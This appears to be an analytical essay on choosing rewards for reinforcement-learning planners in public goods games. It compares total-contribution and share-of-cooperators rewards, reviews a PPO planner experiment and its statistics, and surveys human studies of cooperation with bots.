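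*Beyond the threshold* (Burgess and Thomson, 2023) uses seven years of data on all secondary schools in England to study the switch, which took effect in 2015. Pupils near the old threshold did worse relative to the others. Those above it gained slightly and those below it gained substantially, as the slopes above would predict if teachers had been concentrating on pupils near the line. But the reform also changed the measure from attainment to progress, so removing the threshold may not explain the whole shift.

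People can also stop looking at other information once they have a line. *Bright Lines, Big Effects* examines a period when test scores and proficiency results were temporarily unavailable. It presents evidence that educators pay much less attention to other information about a pupil's performance when they can see whether the pupil has passed. A trained planner wouldn't make this mistake in quite the same way, but its designer might read that 75% of members cooperated and not ask how much they gave.

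The incentive to work near the line carries over to planners because it follows from the arithmetic of a headcount. It may even be stronger for a planner, since a teacher may help a struggling pupil out of duty while a planner responds only to its reward. Several differences weaken the comparison, however:

- A government that gives someone a dollar raises that person's income by a dollar. A planner has to influence behaviour, and a conditional cooperator far below the line may be easier to move than a determined free rider just below it.
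- Contributions spread. If Dan gives more, Eve may follow, so even a share planner can profit from raising someone who is already well above the line. The benefit shows up in other members' contributions.
- A poor person left behind is worse off than those who get help. Frank, by contrast, earns more than Dan or Eve in every round, because he keeps 0.95 tokens and receives the same payout from the pool. The people who lose when the planner abandons him are the other members, unless he gives little because he has little.

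The last difference is also a reason to doubt that a planner should copy the squared poverty measures. Those measures give priority to the poorest person, which is a widely held moral aim. A planner that copied them would give priority to the least generous member, which is useful only if it can get that member to contribute more without disproportionate effort.

### Alternatives to a single line

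The designer could use several lines. C-SAIL, a US research centre on education standards, recommends judging schools by an index with as many performance categories as possible. For a planner, the lines could be at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with each member scoring a third of a point for every line they cross. If the designer keeps adding evenly spaced lines and dividing the point among them, a member who gives 0.62 crosses 62% of the lines and scores 0.62. Averaging the share reward over all possible lines thus gives the total reward divided by the number of members. A designer who can't justify one line over another therefore has a fairly good argument for using the total.

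A smooth score also removes the sudden jump at the line. The score could follow an S-shaped curve that gives a member 0.16 points for contributing 0.3, half a point for 0.5 and 0.84 for 0.7. Or it could rise linearly from 0 points for contributing nothing to 1 point for contributing 0.5, and stay at 1 above that. This capped score is the poverty gap again, with the line at 0.5.

The table compares how much each kind of score rises per unit of expected contribution, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 and no limits at 0 and 1.

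| Score | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Lines at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.52 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| Capped at 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using three lines or the S-shaped curve reduces the advantage of working near the middle but doesn't remove it. With the capped score, the planner gains most by getting the lowest contributors to give more, because their contributions are the least likely to reach the cap. The cap also stops large givers from making up for free riders in the score. But the planner gains almost nothing by getting more from members who already give well over 0.5, even though their extra tokens are worth as much to the group as anyone else's.

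Pairing the share reward with a minimum total guards against a group in which everyone gives just enough to count as a cooperator. With a minimum of 3 tokens, the planner would have to raise the average contribution in a group of four to at least 0.75. The minimum wouldn't help Frank, though, because all three ways of spending the budget in the example bring the total to 1.20, and the share reward still favours Dan and Eve. A strict minimum also sets a second threshold, for the whole group. If the planner gets no reward below that threshold, it has nothing to learn from when the group's total is far below.

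Adding the two rewards has the same limitation. When the budget fixes how much contributions rise, the total is the same however the planner divides the increase, so only the share of cooperators affects whom the planner targets. To get the planner to include Frank, the designer needs a score that gives more weight to a low contributor's first tokens than to further tokens from a high contributor.

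Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, analysed combinations of this kind, which add a fixed loss for being poor to a variable loss that grows faster the poorer someone is. They proved that, among measures that add up each person's loss, only those with a jump at the poverty line can make it best to split the budget between the richest and the poorest of the poor. When there are people just below the line, a small budget should go entirely to them, and only a larger one should be split.

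The same approach works for Dan, Eve and Frank. Suppose the planner gets 0.1 points for each member over the line and loses the square of each member's shortfall from a full token. If contributions don't vary, its best plan is to lift Dan and Eve just over the line and spend the remaining 0.15 on Frank, who then gives 0.20. If the bonus is only 0.01 points, it should spend everything on Frank. The designer therefore has to justify the size of the bonus, which sets how much crossing the line is worth.

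C-SAIL also recommends giving growth more weight than the level reached. This is useful for comparing schools with different intakes, but a planner that always trains on the same kind of group needs it less, because subtracting a fixed starting level would only shift the total reward by a constant. Growth measures also need a reliable starting point. The British Educational Research Association (BERA) pointed out that England could not publish Progress 8 for 2025 and 2026 because the earlier tests used as its baseline were cancelled during the pandemic.

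### When a share reward makes sense

Sometimes the aim is wide participation. A residents' association may want most households to help run it, so that its decisions have broad support, even if three enthusiasts could do all the work. Wide participation can also make a group less fragile. Five members who each give a full token contribute about as much as nine who each give 0.55 (5 and 4.95 tokens), but if one giver stops, the total falls by a fifth with five givers and only a ninth with nine.

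The total can also rise while the number of givers falls sharply, if a few large givers give more. In a group of ten members with unequal endowments, two might give 5 tokens each, five give 1 each and three give nothing. If the two large givers go up to 8 tokens each and the five small givers stop, the total rises from 15 to 16 while the share of givers falls from 70% to 20%. A planner trained on the total reward would gain from this change, but the share reward would fall sharply, as would a capped score with a low cap.

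A line is best justified when a contribution that falls short of it is useless, or nearly so. Fields and Bourguignon defend a jump at the poverty line with a passage from Adam Smith, in which a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone who can afford most of a shirt still feels the full shame. Public goods can work this way too. If each household along a river has to maintain its own stretch of flood wall, a wall built to half the required height may protect nobody, so the number of finished stretches is a better measure of protection than the total number of bricks.

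A weaker argument for the share reward is that members respond to how many others cooperate, so getting more people over the line creates a norm. Early theories did assume that people cooperate once enough of their peers have done so, but Ezaki and colleagues point out that the experiments show a gradual response. If members behave this way, raising Frank's contribution from 0.05 to 0.35 can encourage the others even though he still counts as a defector, and only the total reward reflects the change.

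## Training one planner on each reward and comparing them

A designer can work out on paper when the two rewards could disagree, but has to train planners to find out whether the rewards lead them to learn different things. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained a planner on each reward in the four-member game with a multiplier of 1.6. Both planners raised cooperation a little, by about the same amount and in much the same way. Because they report only one trained planner for each reward, a designer can draw only limited conclusions from the result.

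### The set-up

The three ordinary members are simulated conditional cooperators that learn by the rule adapted from Ezaki and colleagues. Each starts with a random contribution between 0 and 1. After that, the planner can influence them only through its own contribution in each of the 25 rounds.

The planner trained on the total reward ("sum DRL" in the paper, for deep reinforcement learning) can score at most 75 in a game. The planner trained on the share reward ("prop DRL") can score at most 18.75, because its reward is at most 0.75 per round.

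Neither reward counts the planner's own contribution or payoff, so what the planner contributes affects its reward only by changing what the others do later.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker also ran a baseline in which a fourth conditional cooperator takes the planner's place. After training, each planner played 10,000 evaluation games, as did the baseline group. The members followed the same rule in evaluation as in training, so the games did not test the planners with unfamiliar kinds of members.

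### How PPO trains a planner

Both planners learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which gives every possible contribution a probability. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come. After a batch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference, called the advantage, A, is positive if the action did better than the critic predicted.

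To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

L = average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρ held between those two limits. Kulkarni and Brunswicker set ε to 0.3. Suppose the old policy had a 2% chance of contributing 0.9, the planner did so, and more reward followed than the critic predicted. Raising the probability increases L until it reaches 2.6%, which is 1.3 times the old value. After that L stays flat, and this action gives the algorithm no reason to go further. If less reward followed than predicted, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 1.4%.

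The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of an action with a negative advantage has risen to 3%, L includes the full, unclipped loss, so further updates can still lower that probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any limit the average score was −0.39. With clipping it was 0.82 at an ε of 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3.

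Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained each planner for 4 million steps, in 1,000 batches of 4,000. The algorithm went through every batch 30 times, in portions of 128 steps. The batch size, number of passes, portion size, learning rate and clipping limit are all defaults in RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the open-source project Ray. Kulkarni and Brunswicker therefore probably used RLlib and didn't tune the settings for either reward.

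If so, this also clears up how long the planners trained. The paper describes a training step as one game, which would mean 4 million games, but RLlib normally counts each environment move as a step, which here would be one round. The planners would then have trained on 160,000 games of 25 rounds, or 160 games per batch, which is still a lot for a planner that controls only one thing.

The settings also include a "discount factor (λ)" of 1.0. In RLlib, λ instead controls how much the advantage relies on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on the critic's predictions. At 1, it uses the actual rewards up to the end of the game, or to the end of the batch if that comes first. The discount factor, usually written γ, determines how much later rewards count. If γ was below 1, both planners were maximizing something slightly different from the sum of their rewards over the game.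 With a γ of 0.99, for example, the last round would count 79% as much as the first.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker found that the total planner did slightly better during training on convergence, loss and entropy. These results are weak evidence about which reward is better. The loss depends partly on the critic's errors, which are measured in units of reward, and the total reward can reach 3 per round while the share reward can reach only 0.75. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a planner can reach low entropy by settling on bad choices.

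### Results

The table shows the averages over the 10,000 evaluation games in each group.

| | Baseline | Total planner | Share planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contributions per game | 36.995 | 40.035 | 40.268 |
| Reported change from baseline | – | +8.22% | +8.85% |
| Share of contributions over 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.552 | 0.56 |
| Reported change from baseline | – | +12.42% | +14.87% |

Each planner did better than the baseline on both measures. The share planner had slightly higher averages than the contributions planner on both, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.766 for summed contributions and p = 0.139 for the share). If the two rewards conflicted, one would expect each planner to score higher on its own measure, but the contributions planner did not.

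The table lists the rise from 0.491 to 0.56 as 14.87%, but it is 14.1%. The percentage would be right if the higher share were 0.564, so Kulkarni and Brunswicker probably calculated it from a more precise figure and printed the share to two decimals. The gap between the two planners would then be 0.012 instead of 0.008.

They also don't say whose contributions the sums include. The sums probably cover the three ordinary members, whom their charts show. Three members can give at most 75 tokens in a game, which makes the baseline average 0.49 tokens per member per round. If the sums covered all four members, the average would be only 0.37. But 49.1% of contributions were over 0.5, and if those averaged 0.75, they alone would account for the 0.37, so all the other contributions would have to be zero. The same argument suggests that the shares in the table are out of three members and not out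 of four, as in the reward formula.

On this reading, the planners closed only a small part of the gap to full cooperation. The baseline members fell 38 tokens short of the maximum. The total planner recovered 3.0 of these tokens (8%), and the share planner recovered 3.3 (9%).

The two planners reached their results in a similar way. Both gave more than the baseline agents in the first seven rounds, then cut back. The members' contributions began to rise noticeably around round 10, well after the planners had cut back. Since giving doesn't reduce a planner's reward, the planners can't have cut back to save tokens.

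Without a planner, members tended either to start low and go lower, which Kulkarni and Brunswicker call a "doom loop", or to start high and go higher. The doom loop was more common in these baseline games. With either planner, more members were on the upward path in the later rounds.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe some small differences between the two planners. Members who played with the total planner seemed more likely to follow one high contribution with another, and members who played with the share planner seemed to end up on the upper path slightly more often. These observations come from comparing heat maps by eye, and Kulkarni and Brunswicker say the differences are much smaller than those between either planner and the baseline.

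The two paths bring the game close to the two-level case, in which the rewards agree, and the results are fairly consistent with this. Suppose that low contributions averaged l and high ones h in all the groups. The average contribution would then be l + (h − l) × share, and fitting this to the figures for the baseline and the total planner gives l of about 0.17 and h of about 0.83. With those levels, the summed contributions in the share planner's games would be 40.4 to 40.6, depending on whether its share was 0.56 or 0.564, compared with the actual figure of 40.3.

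### What the gain is worth to the group

Each contributed token raises the group's payoff by 0.6 tokens, so the extra 3.04 tokens that the three members contribute under the total planner add about 1.8 tokens, and the extra 3.27 under the share planner add about 2.0. The group receives 100 tokens over the game, one for each of its four members in each of 25 rounds, and could earn 60 more by contributing them all. The 8% or 9% rise in contributions therefore adds at most 2% of the endowment to the group's payoff.

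But that counts only what the three members gave. The planner also replaced a fourth conditional cooperator. All four baseline members follow the same rule, so the fourth must have given about 12.3 tokens per game, a third of what the other three gave together. Kulkarni and Brunswicker don't report how much the planners themselves gave, so the table shows the results for different possible amounts, assuming the three members give 3.04 tokens more than in the baseline.

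| Planner gives over the game | Change in group payoff | Change in the three members' joint earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 11.8 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| 12.3 (same as the member it replaced) | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| 15 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

The members' earnings depend much more on how much the planner contributes than on how much it gets them to contribute. If it contributes as much as the member it replaced, the three members together gain 0.6 tokens, or about 0.2 each on earnings of roughly 32. If it contributes one token less, they earn less than they did before the replacement, even though both rewards have gone up.

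For example, a planner that gave a full token in each of the first seven rounds and 0.2 in the remaining 18 would give 10.6 tokens. The group would be 0.8 tokens better off, but the three members would be 1.5 tokens worse off, and the planner would gain the difference.

The paper doesn't make clear which case applies. Kulkarni and Brunswicker write that both planners settled at levels consistently above the baseline agents, which would put the planners over 12.3 tokens and leave the members better off. They also write that the planners could reduce their contributions once the others had taken over. These statements can both be true if the planners' contributions fell from very high to moderately high. One more row in the paper's table would resolve this.

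### One training run per reward

Kulkarni and Brunswicker compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test. This test pairs every game in one group with every game in another and checks how often the first has the higher score. For the planners against the baseline, the p-values run from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻⁶⁴. (The value 1.318 × 10⁻⁵⁸ appears twice, for two different comparisons, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.)

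These p-values are tiny even though the effect is modest, because each group has 10,000 games. Calculating backwards from the p-values gives only a 56% to 57% chance that a randomly chosen game with a planner beats a randomly chosen baseline game, compared with 50% if the planner made no difference.

By the same calculation, one planner's games beat the other's about 50.1% of the time on summed contributions and 50.6% of the time on the share of cooperators, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Neither difference is significant, but the test had enough games to detect a small one, so these two policies perform almost equally well with these members.

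That finding compares two policies, but a designer needs to compare the two rewards. PPO tries actions at random and usually starts from random settings, so training two planners on the same reward can produce different policies. Suppose that planners trained on the total reward typically bring in 38 to 42 tokens, depending on luck. Then a gap of 0.23 tokens between one total planner and one share planner would be almost no evidence of a difference between the rewards, and playing more games with the same two planners wouldn't help. The designer would need to train several planners on each reward. Schulman and colleagues trained every version of their algorithm three times on each of the seven robotics tasks, with different random seeds. Kulkarni and Brunswicker report no repeated training runs.

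The near-tie is still some evidence that neither reward is much better than the other in this game. If one were, chance would have had to offset nearly all of its advantage, which is unlikely unless training results vary a lot. A small difference, of a token or so per game, could easily have gone unnoticed.

The training settings may also have suited one reward better than the other. RLlib limits how strongly the critic learns from large errors, with a default limit of 10. According to its documentation, this limit is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It should be raised if the critic has to predict large sums. At the start of a game, the total planner's critic has to predict about 40 points and the share planner's about 10. If Kulkarni and Brunswicker also kept this default, the total planner may have had the worse critic. Dividing the total reward by four would have put the two rewards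 on nearly the same scale without changing which policy is best.

The comparison also lacks a simple planner, such as one that gives a full token in every round. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from what the planners learned and how much comes from replacing a conditional cooperator with almost any player who gives generously at the start. If the simple planner did just as well, the choice between the two rewards would hardly matter in this game, because neither would have taught its planner anything useful beyond giving.

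### The simulated members

Members treat a contribution above 0.4 as cooperation, but the share reward only counts contributions above 0.5, so the share planner gets no reward for a satisfied member who gives 0.45 and is about to give more. Contributions in these simulations have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a member expected to give 0.45 gives more than 0.4 in about 60% of rounds and more than 0.5 in about 40%. The share reward was therefore a slightly inaccurate signal of who was about to become more cooperative. This probably did little harm, because members who drift towards high or low contributions don't stay between 0.4 and 0.5 for long. If it did put the share planner at a disadvantage, that planner still kept up with the one trained on total contributions.

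A more basic problem is that the formula for how members learn, as Kulkarni and Brunswicker print it, can give a satisfied member below the line a negative expected contribution. For example, if a member was expected to give 0.1 and did so while the other three gave 0.5 each, the member earns 1.54 tokens. That is well above the 1 token these members aim for, and the formula sets their next expected contribution at −0.09. Nobody can contribute a negative amount, so the code, which is available only on request, must either differ from the printed formula or cut off such values. This matters because the formula determines how hard it is to bring back a member who has started giving little, and the planners' gains come partly from preventing members from starting to do so.

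All members are also of the same type. Kulkarni and Brunswicker acknowledge this limitation and note that real groups include free riders and unconditional cooperators. If free riders were as common as they were among Fallucchi and colleagues' participants, about 53% of randomly formed groups of three would contain at least one.

A mixed group would be harder for both planners, but it could also make the two rewards favor different actions. For example, a member who always gives half of what the others give on average would give only 0.5 tokens even if everyone else gave a full token, and so would never count as a cooperator. Raising this member's contributions would directly increase the total planner's reward but not the share planner's. This case is plausible because many real conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the others. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this kind of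 difference because its three members all followed the same rule.

Human players could replace the simulated members. *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used the same group format online, with three people and one bot in a repeated public goods game. The bot wasn't a trained planner, but two trained planners, one for each reward, could take its place.

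### Later work

Kulkarni and Brunswicker posted their paper in September 2024, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. In February 2026, Sabine Brunswicker's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed it only as a preprint and showed no follow-up. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or published another direct comparison of planners trained on total contributions and on the share of cooperators.

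The closest later studies compare the share of cooperators with welfare, not total contributions, and use mathematical models of incentives instead of trained planners. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds a significant gap in spending per individual between incentives chosen to maximize cooperation and those chosen to maximize welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) also finds a systematic gap, for both rewards and punishments. In these models the institution pays for the incentives, whereas Kulkarni and Brunswicker's planners could give as much as they liked without losing any reward. The studies therefore don't contradict the nearly equal results of the two planners.

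Later research on trained planners has had other goals. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* bases the planner's reward on the members' average resources and uses cooperation as one measure of its performance. The planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% in simulated networks where equal sharing had led to almost none. It had far more influence than Kulkarni and Brunswicker's planners because it decided how to divide the proceeds of every pool, so the result can't show whether rewarding it directly for cooperation would have worked better or worse.

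## Explaining why both planners learned to give early

Kulkarni and Brunswicker's two planners had different rewards, but both gave heavily in the first seven rounds and then cut back. The way the simulated members learn explains most of this. It also suggests that a planner that can only change its own contribution will seldom face a choice that the total reward and the share reward score very differently.

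### The rule the members follow

The members learn by the Bush-Mosteller rule, which came out of mathematical psychology in the 1950s. Each member has an expected contribution p, and in every round the simulation draws the member's actual contribution at random around p. The member then compares its payoff r with a fixed aspiration of 1 token, which is what everyone earns when nobody gives. The gap between them sets the stimulus:

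s = tanh(0.4 × (r − 1))

The function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small numbers, so a payoff of 1.3 gives a stimulus of about 0.12. A positive stimulus strengthens what the member just did, and a negative one weakens it. In the form that Ezaki and colleagues published, the next expected contribution is:

| The member gave | Payoff of 1 or more | Payoff below 1 |
|---|---|---|
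| 0.4 or more | p + (1 − p)s, a rise | p + ps, a fall |
| Less than 0.4 | p − ps, a fall | p − (1 − p)s, a rise |

Members never look at what the others gave. They resemble conditional cooperators only because others' contributions raise their payoffs, and members who give and are satisfied with their payoff then give more.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker print the rule with the two formulas in the bottom row swapped, apparently by mistake. The swap is why the printed version can send a member's expected contribution below zero. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) restate the rule in the original order and point out that it always keeps p between 0 and 1.

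If the slip is in the code as well as the paper, a satisfied member at 0.2 would fall four times as fast, so a planner that made such members richer would do much more damage. However, Kulkarni and Brunswicker show that their members respond to the group in much the same way as the original ones, which is some evidence that the code is right. All the calculations below use the original form.

### How well the rule fits human play

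Ezaki and colleagues simulated the rule and checked whether the overall pattern resembled published experiments. They didn't fit the rule to individuals' choices. The pattern was similar over a fairly wide range of settings, which for public goods games includes aspirations up to 1 and cooperation thresholds up to 0.4. Kulkarni and Brunswicker gave their members an aspiration of 1 and a threshold of 0.4, both at the upper edge of that range.

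The simulated players were also "moody". Those who had just given a lot responded to the others' contributions, while those who had just given little responded weakly or not at all.

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, then fitted the rule to data from people. Two hundred Japanese students played 20 rounds in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6, half of them with the same partners throughout. These are the results for the students with fixed partners, the condition closest to the planners' game. The AIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better.

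| Model | AIC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Moody conditional cooperation | 715 | 0.08 |
| Roth-Erev, another reinforcement learning rule | 745 | 0.09 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 820 | 0.09 |
| Plain conditional cooperation | 1,316 | 0.12 |

The Bush-Mosteller rule did about as well as its main rivals and much better than plain conditional cooperation. When partners changed every round, it beat the moody model on AIC. But an error of 0.09 means that a typical prediction missed by about 0.3 of the endowment, so none of these models predicts an individual's next contribution closely.

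The details of the fit are less encouraging for the planner experiment. The aspiration that best fitted the students was below the smallest payoff they could get, so according to the fitted model they were never dissatisfied. In the simulation, dissatisfaction makes generous members give less when the others give little.

Students who had given half or less also tended to give more when the others had given more (a correlation of 0.33 with fixed partners). The simulated members do the reverse. When a member gives little and the others give a lot, it earns a high payoff for giving little and cuts its contribution further.

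### What the planner's gift does to each member

A member's payoff exceeds 1 when 0.4 times the total contributions is more than the member's own contribution. A member is therefore satisfied as long as it gives no more than twice the average of the other three players. A member who gives nothing is always satisfied, so it starts giving again only if a random draw raises its contribution above 0.4 and the resulting payoff is high.

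Each token from the planner adds 0.4 to every member's payoff, and so up to 0.16 to every member's stimulus. What happens next depends on where the member is:

- A satisfied member at 0.7 gives about 0.05 more than it otherwise would have.
- A dissatisfied member at 0.7 gives about 0.11 more, because the gift cancels some of the dissatisfaction.
- A member at 0.2 gives about 0.03 less.

The same gift therefore leads high givers to give more and low givers to give less, which fits the two diverging paths in the experiment. In a mixed group it usually raises contributions more than it lowers them, since a member who already gives almost nothing can't give much less.

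Suppose the three members start at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and always give exactly what the rule expects of them. If the planner gives nothing for seven rounds, they end at 0.54, 0.53 and 0.06, for a total of 1.12. If it gives a full token each round, they end at 0.86, 0.84 and 0.01, for a total of 1.71. The low giver ends near zero in both cases, but the other two rise only when the planner gives.

Gifts are worth most at the start. First contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 60% of members begin at 0.4 or above. Many of them are generous people in stingy groups, and without help their contributions start to fall immediately. If a gift in round 2 prevents this, the member can contribute for another 23 rounds, which also raises the others' payoffs. A gift in round 25 comes too late to affect the planner's reward.

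It is harder to say why the planners cut back, since giving costs them nothing under either reward. The rule suggests several reasons, depending on how the group has turned out:

- If all three members give equally, they keep each other satisfied even when the planner gives nothing. At 0.9 each, a full token from the planner would raise their next contributions by less than 0.02.
- If two members give equally and the third gives nothing, the planner has to give at least half as much as each of the two to keep them satisfied. With givers at 0.8, that is 0.4.
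- If all three give very little, further gifts mostly reward them for it, and the planner does slightly better by withholding.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker report contributions averaged over 10,000 games. If the games were a mixture of these cases, average giving would appear to fall from very high to more moderate. Training may also have left the later contributions somewhat arbitrary, because the reward hardly depends on them.

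Kulkarni and Brunswicker explain the same behaviour differently, saying that the planners establish a social norm early on and the members then maintain it. But nothing in the members' rule represents a norm. If someone outside the game gave each member 0.4 tokens in every early round, the members would respond exactly as they do when a planner gives a full token.

### One round ahead under each reward

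The table compares what the members do after a gift of 1 and after a gift of 0, to show whether the two rewards favour different actions. It assumes that each member has just given exactly its expected contribution. "Cooperators" is the expected number of members who give more than 0.5 in the next round, when their contributions vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The figures ignore the limits at 0 and 1.

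| Members now at | Next total: gift of 1 | Next total: gift of 0 | Cooperators: gift of 1 | Cooperators: gift of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| 0.45, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.45, 0.38, 0.38 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.916 | 0.913 |

In the first group, both rewards favour giving. The planner's gift keeps the member at 0.7 from becoming dissatisfied and raises the member at 0.6, though it slightly lowers the member at 0.2.

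In the second group, giving barely changes the total reward, because the gift raises the first member's contribution by about as much as it lowers the other two members' contributions. The share reward clearly favours giving, because it rises most when a member near 0.5 moves up. The gift moves the first member from 0.44 to 0.53, and the other two are unlikely to count as cooperators with or without it.

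In the third group, only the total reward differs clearly between giving and withholding, and it is higher when the planner withholds. Two members are just below 0.4, where they can still fall a fair way and the rule treats them as defectors. A gift makes defecting more advantageous. The share reward is almost the same either way, because a gift improves the first member's chance of crossing 0.5 and this offsets the others' worse chances.

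If the simulation redraws contributions that fall outside the range 0 to 1, as Ezaki and colleagues did, the near-tie in the second group reverses, to 1.09 with the gift and 1.08 without. The preferences in the other two groups stay the same.

The case for withholding in the third group depends on knowing whether each member will give at least 0.4. The planner doesn't know this, because it chooses its contribution in the same round as the members. A member expected to give 0.38 gives 0.4 or more in about 46% of rounds, and in those rounds a gift encourages cooperation. Averaged over the possible draws, a gift of 1 raises the third group's next total by roughly 0.04 tokens instead of lowering it by 0.03. On average, gifts raise the next contributions of members expected to give more than about 0.3 and lower those of members expected to give less.

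So in all three groups, a planner that can't foresee the draws does better by giving, whichever reward it uses. This suggests a simple reason why the two planners' results were nearly identical. A planner that can only give to everyone at once can choose only how much to give. It can't help the member near 0.5 and leave out the one at 0.2, and the two rewards differ most on choices of that kind. The rewards can still favor different amounts, but only when the gift's good and bad effects nearly cancel, so the choice makes little difference.

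That explanation is an inference from the members' rule. Kulkarni and Brunswicker didn't test it, and the calculations cover only the next round, while the planners were trained on whole games. A fairly direct test would be to retrain the planner on each reward, this time letting it divide its token among the members in any proportion. If the explanation is right, the share planner should then favour members near 0.5 more than the total planner does.

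### Does early giving work on people?

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the raw data from 14 economic experiments in which one group member, the leader, contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. In the 11 experiments that also had groups without a leader, leadership raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment. For each extra token the leader gave, followers gave about 0.7 more. Contributions still declined over time, but more slowly than without a leader. This difference in speed is no longer significant if one of the studies is left out.

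Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, also found that leaders raise contributions and that followers give about 79% of what the leader gives. In both analyses, leaders earn less than their followers. That might discourage a human leader, but not a planner whose reward doesn't depend on its own earnings.

People don't need to move first to have this effect. *Suckers or saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reports four studies of "consistent contributors", who give in every round whatever the others do. Other members gave more when their group had one, and the consistent contributors didn't seem to lose by giving. Members could see how much each of the others had given, according to Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*, a summary from Northwestern University's business school.

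In the planners' game, the members notice only that their payoffs have gone up. The closest human experiment is in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), which put three people and a bot in each group for ten rounds and showed the people only the group's total and their own payoff. Some bots gave all 100 of their tokens every round, some gave nothing, and some matched the group's previous average. With a multiplier of 1.5, the generous bot added 37.5 tokens to each person's payoff per round. Relative to the endowment, that is nearly the same boost as a full gift from the planner.

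The bot's behavior made almost no difference to how much people gave. In all conditions, people started by giving about 40 to 50 tokens and ended at about 30 to 40. In the regression, people with a free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people with a generous one, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more. The regression adjusts for what the others gave in the previous round, which may remove part of the bot's influence, but the unadjusted averages also largely overlapped. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the two other people in each group and the lack of individual feedback weakened the bot's signal.

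However, visibility alone may not be enough. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had groups of 16 people play a public goods game for 30 rounds with their network neighbours, whose choices they could see. Without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. Giving each person one bot neighbour that always cooperated didn't materially change this decline. Each person also had four or five human neighbours, so the bot was a smaller part of the group than a planner among three members.

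Bots that also offered people the chance to cut a tie with a defector did much better, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. When the bots instead offered people new ties to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%, probably because this helped defectors form ties with people they could exploit. Unlike the planners, these bots could treat cooperators and defectors differently.

High giving therefore seems to work on people when they can see who is giving and the giver is a large part of a small group. There is little sign that it works through higher payoffs alone, as it does in the simulation. A designer using such a planner with people should probably show them the planner's contributions.

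Cutting back after the first few rounds is riskier with people than in the simulation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed artificial players that gave either everything or nothing among human players, who saw each neighbour's contribution. People were as likely to give less in response to low contributors as to give more in response to high ones. If they respond to a planner in the same way, they may give less when it stops giving generously, whereas a simulated group of three equal givers would keep contributing.

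## Charging the planner for what it spends

Kulkarni and Brunswicker didn't charge their planners for giving, but a charge would have made little difference in their game. Each token the planner gives brings the other three members 1.2 tokens, more than it costs, even if nobody responds.

A planner that pays people to cooperate can usually get more cooperation by paying more, which raises both the total reward and the share reward. But if part of the money is lost in the transfer, each cooperator can cost more than the group gains, and a planner trained on either reward would still keep paying.

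### Net welfare and incentive efficiency

Net welfare is the group payoff, including any incentives the members receive, minus what the planner spends. The effect of spending on net welfare depends on incentive efficiency, a, the change in a member's payoff per unit spent. If the planner spends 1 token and the member gets 0.8 because the rest goes to administration, a is 0.8. At an efficiency of 1, a payment only moves tokens from the budget to the member, and net welfare stays the same. Efficiency can exceed 1 if people value an incentive more than it costs to provide, as they might with a cheap public award.

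Spending M tokens on payments therefore lowers net welfare by (1 − a) × M, apart from any change in behaviour. Fines lower it by more, (1 + a) × M, because the planner spends M on enforcement and the defectors lose a × M. This assumes the fined tokens vanish. If the planner keeps them as revenue, the fine itself is only a transfer and the loss is M.

In the four-member public goods game, group payoff is 4 + 0.6 S, where S is the sum of all contributions, so with payments to members

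net welfare = 4 + 0.6 S − (1 − a) × M

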